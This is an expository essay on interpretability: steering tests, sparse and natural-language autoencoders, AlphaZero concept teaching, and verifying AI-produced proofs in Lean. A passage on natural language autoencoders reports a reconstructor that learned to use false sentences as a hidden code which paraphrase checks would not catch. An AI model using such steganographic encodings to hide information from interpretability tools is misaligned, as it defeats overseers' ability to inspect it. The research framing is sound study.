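Both interventions can mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, reports that ablation often produces false negatives. This may be because other features carry the same information. The study uses steering in both directions instead, although steering can push a model into states it wouldn't normally reach. Pushing a feature in the wrong direction by mistake can also hide its effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), code that always pushed features in the positive direction measured an effect of exactly 0.0 for a feature that pointed the other way.

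Any large intervention can disrupt a model, so the researchers repeat theirs along random directions at the same strength. Suppose the "a" pattern appears in 35 of 100 outputs when they steer along the candidate direction, and in 20 of 100 when they steer along random ones. If they picked this candidate from thousands because its result was striking, luck could explain the gap. They therefore have to fix the direction, the outcome and the analysis, then repeat the test on fresh data.

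Pierucci and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor:

BF = P(data | the candidate has its own effect) / P(data | only context and general disruption matter).

In a simple version of the example, the Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that each group of outputs has its own unknown rate with the hypothesis that both groups share one. If every rate is equally likely in advance, 35 in 100 against 20 in 100 gives a Bayes factor of only about 2.6 in favor of separate rates. The same percentages in a new test with 300 outputs per group would give about 450.

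Even a Bayes factor of 450 may not be conclusive. If only one in 1,000 candidates has an effect of its own, a candidate with that Bayes factor has only about a 31% chance of being one of them. The Bayes factor also doesn't measure the size of the effect or show whether the structure has a human meaning, and it supports a causal claim only because the researchers intervened.

If the effect holds up, the researchers map the structure's geometry, including its shape, its neighbors, and the transformations that leave it unchanged. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and others, who found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and use that circle in calculations. An observer with no word for Monday could still discover the seven-step cycle and predict that moving seven steps forward returns to the start.

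The researchers look for a label only after that. They can test a label by using it to predict when the structure will be active on new inputs. A structure becomes a candidate xeno-representation if its effects stay stable while the proposed labels fail or keep changing.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more possible distinctions than people have descriptions. They treat the model's internal states as an infinite set, and a property as any subset of those states. A description in words, symbols or code is a finite string, so one could list all the descriptions in order of length. Cantor proved that no list can cover every subset of an infinite set, so some properties must have no description.

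The argument is valid, but it applies to anything with continuous states, including a cup of tea. Most sets of possible temperatures have no finite description, but that doesn't make tea conceptually alien. The argument covers every possible way of dividing up the states, while M contains only the distinctions a model uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and treat the existence of xeno-representations as an empirical question.

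Real networks store numbers to limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and every property of those states has a finite description, even if it is only a list of the states that have the property. The argument is then about how long the description must be. For example, 30 units that are each on or off have 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. Most properties of those states need a description of about 1.07 billion bits, or 134 megabytes, which is more than anyone could take in.

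But only an enormous network could compute a typical one of these properties, because a network's weights describe what it computes. An artificial neuron that reads all 30 units needs only 30 weights and a threshold. Any distinction a model uses therefore has a description no longer than the model itself. Counting properties doesn't show whether people can turn that description into a concept they understand.

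The xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical. An "echoid" would make distant tokens more likely to share a spelling feature, which is odd but easy to state. A "latent attractor" would pull the internal states from unrelated inputs toward one region, and no known property would explain which inputs it affects. They also imagine steering a model from love toward Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two points have a midpoint, so they acknowledge that the one between these concepts is interesting only if it plays a role in the model's computation.

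They suggest that training agents together could produce xeno-representations, because it would favor distinctions that help the agents coordinate, whether or not people also make them. Joint training did change the English that Lee and colleagues' translation models produced, but an unreadable message can still have an ordinary meaning.

### Readable features with no effect

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find structure without choosing a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a model's activations x and computes

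f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at or near zero. Each entry is a feature, which researchers try to name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested this tool on small models for which they knew roughly what to expect. They trained the models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. Over 99% of the strings the models generated were valid.

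One feature in the bracket model became active when the number of unclosed brackets passed a threshold, such as 11 when the average was 8.3. To an observer who listed the brackets that activated it without counting how many were still unclosed, the selection would look arbitrary. That observer might report that the feature had no human meaning, when the right label is "deeply nested". Showing that the feature was stable wouldn't reveal the mistake.

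The arithmetic language puts each operator before its operands, so a model has to keep count of how many more expressions a sequence needs. Menon and colleagues found a feature that was active exactly when one more was needed. If the model used this feature to determine when to stop, changing its value should have changed the output. They fixed it at its highest value, at zero, and at the negative of its highest value. In their examples, the model still added exactly the number of expressions needed every time, whether that was one, two, four or eight. Fixing a feature for adjectives had essentially no effect on how often the English model produced adjectives.

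The arithmetic model must keep count somehow, since it finishes the sequences correctly, but it apparently didn't use this feature to do so. An observer who relied on the label would correctly conclude that the model keeps count but would be mistaken about how.

The results also depended heavily on the autoencoder's setup. With one setup, replacing the arithmetic model's activations with their reconstructions left 99.88% of its output valid on average, but with a different normalization method, none of the output was valid. Menon and colleagues found more features with real effects when they added a training term that rewards causal relevance, though they describe this as preliminary.

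The models were tiny, so the findings don't show that most features in large models are inactive, but large models need similar tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering had different effects on different prompts and sometimes went against the intended direction.

Sparse autoencoders also miss some of what is in the activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps the missing part as an error term, so researchers can include it when they trace the causes of a behavior. Xeno-representations could be in that error term, but so could noise and familiar concepts that the autoencoder failed to separate.

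### Explanations in English

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) are a more recent alternative to sparse autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's features afterward, whereas an NLA uses an English description in place of the features.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

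Accuracy here is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 10 and the NLA gives 3, the fraction is 0.7. After first learning from summaries that Claude had written, the NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and they finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In a separate experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. The model's rhyme changed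 to match about half the time.

But nothing in the training objective requires a description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false details about the text, such as a historical source that wasn't there. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighboring tokens. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that with more training, the explanations predict a model's behavior better but contain more unsupported details.

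The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which some NLAs started training from deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After training, such an NLA could reconstruct activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The reconstructor had apparently learned to use false sentences as a code.

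Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and these changes did little harm to the reconstruction. But a code in which "dogs" stands for recipes, as "punk" could stand for "child" in the translation game, would survive all three changes. The bad-guess experiment used a fairly small model, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to the largest ones.

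A high score can also come from copying the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. This version's descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. The paper doesn't consider this a major problem at present, because the 12-position version still did well on other tests.

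An NLA is poorly suited to finding xeno-representations because its descriptions are always in English. If an activation carried a distinction that no human concept matches, the verbalizer would still produce whatever English text helped the reconstructor most. The 20% to 40% of variance that the descriptions fail to capture may include such distinctions, but it also includes ordinary details.

### What a model is ready to say

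Another method separates what a model can readily put into words from the rest of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the same and later positions. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

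Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output step gives a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The "J-space" contains the points that researchers can make by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

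They then split the model's full internal pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They repeated the swap with each part, at the same strength, across 14 categories and counted how often the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
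|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part of the concept outside it | 5% |

The part of the pattern outside the J-space had no effect when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. The model therefore relies almost entirely on a small part of the pattern when it names a concept.

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but the rest also reflects concepts that people have names for. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The word "adjective" appeared among the top J-space readings when they asked for the next word's part of speech, but not when they asked for the next word itself, even though the model produced an adjective. In the second case, the model used a familiar grammatical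 distinction without preparing to output its name.

The method is also limited to single tokens, so it can miss familiar concepts that take several tokens to express, and its vocabulary has no entry for a distinction that has no word.

### The same picture from different networks

Inferring a system's internal organization from its output alone can fail badly, as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper examines a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. A small network produces each image by taking a pixel's position and returning its color. Researchers can also draw every neuron's response as an image, which makes the network unusually easy to inspect.

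A second network, with an equivalent structure but random starting weights, then learned to reproduce the skull through stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. The two skulls look the same.

Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, only the final output is symmetrical, with no symmetry in any of the 12 inner layers. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

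Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do work that a single piece could do, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network might contain tidy features that don't line up with individual neurons. They looked along other directions and also varied many weights at once, but the disorder remained. This is good evidence about the skull and two other images they studied, but their suggestion that large language models are fractured in the same way is a hypothesis. They point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. That is consistent with fractured arithmetic,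 though it is a small test of an old model.

Evolved systems won't necessarily be easy to interpret, either. People selected the images in Picbreeder, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that this favored networks in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. A search guided by an automatic scorer doesn't have this selection pressure.

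A search for labels might also fail because a representation is fractured. The trained network draws a symmetrical skull but has no single structure for symmetry. An observer could mistake the scattered pieces of this familiar concept for one that has no human name.

### Agreement between models

If different models ended up with the same representations, one might hope that those representations reflect the world and that people would recognize them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images.

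Researchers test whether two models share a representation by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual similarity scores can rise just because the networks are wider or deeper. It corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from many random shuffles of the data, which might pair one model's representation of a dog with another's representation of a bridge. Similarity that remains after shuffling is not evidence that the models represent the items alike.

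After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the models' overall arrangements disappeared. The same items were still neighbors across models, but the distances between them differed. For instance, two models might both place wolves and foxes near dogs but differ in which is closer. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim, that models converge on shared neighborhoods, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

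*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the dispute by organizing standards of agreement into a single structure. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top of that structure, but its evidence came from overlap between neighbors, which is near the bottom. The evidence can therefore be sound without supporting the claim.

Even the strongest form of agreement wouldn't guarantee that people could understand the representations. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept. For example, image models might all learn to separate photographs by faint traces of the camera's processing because those traces help with prediction. A list of neighbors also has no labels, so an observer could know exactly which items the models group together without knowing why.

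Agreement between models is more useful for identifying a structure than for judging its importance. A structure that recurs in independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one training run, and researchers can test whether altering it has the same effect in each model. But a structure found in only one model may still control what that model does.

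## Teaching a machine's concepts to people

People can sometimes learn a concept that nobody has named. Chess players, for example, pick up patterns from worked positions long before they can describe them. An observer who finds an unlabeled structure in a machine can try to teach it to people, then check whether they can use it in cases they haven't seen.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes teaching as a test of machine discovery. It calls a program a weak learner if its predictions improve with data, and a strong learner if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which participants couldn't reliably infer a relation from examples, but when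 given a symbolic definition that a program had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

People get better at most tasks with practice, so a higher score after a lesson is weak evidence that the lesson helped unless it is compared with the scores of people who practiced without the lesson.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a simpler test, in which a person predicts whether a machine's concept applies to a new example and the researcher compares the answer with the machine's. The model could also tutor the person, giving examples and writing quizzes to find gaps in their understanding. This test needs a baseline too. If a concept applies to 10% of chess positions, someone who has learned nothing can be right 90% of the time by always answering no. Using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept lowers that score to 50%.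 Even a person who does well on the balanced test might recognize a type of position without knowing what to do in it.

### From lines of play to a vector

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't have, and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that AlphaZero's network contains many concepts that human players use, even though it learned only from games against itself.

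AlphaZero combines its network with a search through sequences of moves and replies, then plays the first move of the line that looks best. Since a plan takes several moves, the researchers looked for concepts in whole lines instead of single positions. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In those positions, the stronger version may be using something it learned late in training.

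For each position, they compared the line the search preferred with lines it rated lower, including some that branched off a move or two later. They left out pairs with similar ratings, because the choice between them might be arbitrary. They then recorded the network's activations at each step and looked for a vector v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and inferior lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing the sum tends to leave most entries at zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains nothing irrelevant. As written, the inequality allows v to be all zeros, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher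 by some margin.

Suppose a network has only three activations and the margin is 1. In one comparison, subtracting the inferior line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 0, −3). The smallest vector that works is (0, 0, −⅓), which uses only the third activation. A second comparison gives (2, 1, 0), and the first vector fails because it gives both lines the same score. The smallest vector that works for both comparisons is (½, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation. More comparisons therefore help rule out vectors that fit by accident.

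Schut and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. It can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations, and it searches for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may combine several.

Once the researchers have a vector for a concept, they can search for other positions where the vector scores the preferred line above an inferior one at every step. They call these positions prototypes and can find them without knowing what the concept is.

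### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

Many candidate vectors fit only one position or capture something players already know. The researchers first tried teaching each concept to another network to remove the ones that don't generalize.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, the researchers used the latest version that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero on less than 20% of the prototypes. The student could therefore play chess but didn't seem to know the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

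For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on the prototypes improved much more on the concept. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better chess lessons in general, and only part of the gain may come from the concept itself. Unlike human students, these students also had the same design and early training as their teacher.

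The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. Before they entered the network, the positions had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans, so greater variety on the board doesn't explain the difference.

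To score a concept's novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct its vector from the main directions in the human games, and again from the main directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error of the first reconstruction minus the error of the second. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

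A vector counts as "novel" here if AlphaZero's encoding of human games reconstructs it less well than the encoding of AlphaZero's own games does. This doesn't measure what people know, since a grandmaster might have known an idea for years without getting to play it, or might have considered it in many games and rejected it. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's games, because the vectors came from them. The filter is a reasonable way to shorten the list, but only chess players can say whether the remaining ideas are new to them.

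### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

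The players worked at home, according to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They had two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour to study the solutions. A correct move counted as a mistake if the player's reasoning was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
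| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles (13 of 52) before studying the solutions and 47% (24 of 51) afterward. They called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new". One described an idea as useful but "not natural", and one commented that a move was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

This is encouraging, but four players can't show how well such teaching works in general. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too small. Because scores are counted in whole puzzles, even the least varied changes that fit the published totals would give a standard error of about 0.32. The average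 gain could still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published error were right. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

The study also had no control for practice. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without them, by solving the puzzles and thinking about them for an hour. They may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers accept this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles based on other concepts. The researchers used a similar control for the student networks, but recruiting a second group of world champions would be much harder.

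*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that people need new words for machine concepts, says this study shows that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". This is too confident, because the evidence for learning is thin and the concepts may not be very alien. The researchers describe the plans as combining familiar ideas in positions where people wouldn't normally use them. That makes the plans closer to unlikely ideas, like AlphaGo's move 37, than to distinctions for which people have no concept.

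One of the puzzles helps show what understanding would involve. White has a natural move that brings a bishop to a good square near the center. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn at it, and then brings it back to that square. The pawn move weakens the defense of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 points together. This exchange leaves White better if the pawn has moved, but losing if it hasn't.

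A player who understood this plan could explain why the detour matters and would know not to sacrifice the queen if the pawn were still on its original square. Matching AlphaZero's first move on a new puzzle is weaker evidence of understanding, even with a check on the player's reasoning. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two. The grandmaster may have understood part of the idea, or may only have picked up a rough sense of what AlphaZero tends to play. To find out which, researchers could change one feature of a position, such as where the pawn stands, and ask the player whether the plan still works. Schut and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

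### Evidence with a comparison group

Researchers have also taught people machine-discovered strategies outside board games. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used AI to discover good ways of planning and teach them to people. Brinkmann and colleagues' 2026 experiment with networks of gains and losses went further by testing whether people can pass a machine's strategy on to others. It also had the kind of comparison group the chess study lacked.

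The experiment had 1,155 human participants. Some groups started with machine players, and others were all human. In both, players in later generations each chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried the same puzzles themselves, so the all-human groups had the same practice and the same chance to learn from others. After the first generation, the groups that started with machine players still scored about 309 points higher on average. Their lead was about 229 points in the last generation, even though machines had played only in the first.

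Memorizing moves wouldn't have been enough, because each new puzzle used a different network. The researchers also asked players to describe their strategy in writing. In each generation of the groups that started with machines, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned deliberately accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the all-human groups. The rest may have copied the strategy without being able to state it, or may not have bothered to write it down, since they knew later players wouldn't see their descriptions.

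This is much better evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy, but the strategy is also much easier to learn than AlphaZero's concepts. One sentence is enough to explain that early losses can lead to larger rewards. The researchers in the chess study had to use examples partly because they couldn't describe AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them.

Professional Go provides a larger body of evidence from outside the laboratory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. As the professionals' decisions improved in recent years, they also played more moves that nobody had played before. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have improved" human decisions. That caution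 is sensible because other things also changed over those years.

The timing supports the idea that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effects on elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

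The review also describes a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This comparison is valuable because nearly everyone who studies the game seriously now uses such programs, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. But military service could affect a player's practice in other ways, and a small improvement might not reach statistical significance.

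The Go evidence makes it fairly likely that superhuman programs have improved human play, but memorized openings could account for some of the improvement. Better play in the middle of the game would be stronger evidence of understanding, because players soon reach positions nobody has seen before and have to choose their own moves.

### Asking for a readable answer

Researchers can ask a system to produce its answer in a form people can read, such as a program or an equation, instead of extracting a concept from a network's activations. People can then study the answer even if the system that produced it is still hard to understand.

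*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an early success for this approach. One of the problems given to FunSearch was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line, where lines can wrap around from 2 back to 0. In four dimensions, the points correspond to the 81 cards in the game Set, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set. The largest such group has 20 cards. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 of the 6,561 points, compared with the previous record of 496.

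FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each candidate point a priority, rather than listing the 512 points directly. A fixed routine then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Mathematicians can read the function to look for the pattern behind the choices.

A similar function for a related problem builds a collection of 792 vectors, each with 12 entries, which mathematicians can use to construct large cap sets in much higher dimensions. The researchers noticed that the function treats the 12 entries as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group of a vector in the collection always gives a vector that is also in the collection. This symmetry was useful to the researchers, who had not built it into the search.

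They then restricted the search to collections with this type of symmetry. Each of the four groups has three possible rotations, giving 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so choosing one vector can settle the choice of up to 81. The smaller search space let them work with longer vectors. The first collection had raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with each added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the new results raised it to 2.2202.

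Here people took an idea from a machine's output and used it on new cases, which is a good sign of understanding. But their understanding was partial, because they knew the symmetry existed and made the search easier, while the code didn't show why such symmetrical collections should be so good.

Readable code can also describe how a system searched for a result rather than the result itself. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. The program AlphaEvolve evolved was a procedure for searching for such methods, and someone could understand every line of it without knowing why the search succeeded. The method it found is a list of 48 products with instructions for combining them. Anyone can check it by algebra, but checking it doesn't show why 48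 products are enough or whether 47 would be.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes two ways to use AlphaEvolve. In search mode, it evolves programs that look for a good answer to one case. In generalizer mode, it has to write a program that works for problems of different sizes, and researchers can test the program on sizes not used in the search. The second kind of program is more likely to contain a general idea that people can learn, because it can't succeed by storing one good answer.

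The teaching test works for programs too. Researchers could give people the code and ask them to predict the effect of deleting a line, or to adapt the code to a related problem. A comparison group could study only the code's output. If the people who read the code do no better, the code may be readable only in the sense that they can follow each instruction.

An equation can be shorter than a program and still not explain its main idea. Leonhard Euler noticed in the 18th century that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Anyone who knows basic algebra can read the formula and check all 40 cases, but neither explains why the formula gives so many primes in a row. The explanation involves a number system built from the square root of −163, which doesn't appear in the formula. It also leads to a proof that 41 is the largest prime p for which n² + n + p is prime for every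 n from 0 to p − 2, which nobody could establish by testing larger primes one at a time.

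## Checking that a claimed discovery is correct, new and properly credited

People can read a machine's answer and learn something false, or something mathematicians have known for decades. In 2026, AI companies announced answers to several famous problems, and outsiders had to decide whether each answer was right, whether it was new and who deserved credit. Six checks cover most of this work.

1. **State the claim in terms that experts accept.** "AI solves fluid flow" is too vague for anyone to check.
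2. **Confirm that any formal statement means the same thing.** A computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.
3. **Check the proof, or repeat the experiment.**
4. **Search for earlier work,** including work in other fields that uses different names for the same ideas.
5. **Establish what people supplied,** such as the choice of problem, hints along the way and corrections afterward.
6. **Ask specialists how important the result is.**

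A reviewer who skips the first two checks can spend months on a proof of the wrong statement. The order of the other checks is more flexible. For example, searching the literature is often quicker than reading a long proof, so a reviewer might do it sooner.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes every definition and every step in formal notation, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely.

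The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) argues that nobody has to take a company's word for the mathematics, since anyone can run this check. That is mostly right, but the check applies only to the theorem as someone typed it.

For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Whether an odd number can be perfect is a very old question. Suppose a system leaves out "other than itself" when it defines a perfect number. Every number n above 1 is divisible by 1 and n, which already add up to n + 1, so no number above 1 fits this definition. Lean would accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect, and every step would be correct.

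Lean can't detect this mistake because it has no access to what mathematicians mean by "perfect". A reviewer could find it in a minute by testing the definition on 6, which is a perfect number but doesn't satisfy the definition.

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. An author can also leave a placeholder where a step should be, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. These are easier to find because Lean can list everything a proof assumes. In January 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed how the author of an earlier Lean claim about the Navier–Stokes problem had stated the problem, and one joked that the effort was helping to build a list of things not to do.

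A careful reviewer reads the statement and every definition it depends on, tests the definitions on known cases, lists the axioms and runs the check again on a separate computer. This can be quick even when the proof is very long. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the organization that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof one day after he announced it. They could work that fast because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, and people didn't have to read the millions of other lines, which Lean's kernel checked.

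Alpöge said he found the proof with Claude. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and the model later contributed several surprising and crucial steps. This account of who did what comes from Alpöge, and the Lean certificate doesn't cover it.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 square grid of points has 180 pairs one grid step apart but 288 pairs √5 steps apart, because a point can have neighbors in eight directions at that distance (one step along and two across, or the reverse). Shrinking the grid until √5 steps equals one unit gives 100 points with 288 unit distances.

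Erdős used larger grids and better-chosen distances to show that n points can have about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a positive constant. The exponent gradually falls toward 1 as n grows. He conjectured that this is also true for the arrangements with the most unit distances. In 1984, other mathematicians proved that the number of unit distances can't grow faster than n^(4/3), which left a wide gap between the proven limit and the conjectured one.

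In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Its result is that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances. Experts easily agreed that this was the right claim, because Erdős had stated the conjecture in print and offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof in a few pages. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of number systems of increasing degree, meaning that each system needs more whole numbers than the last to specify an element.

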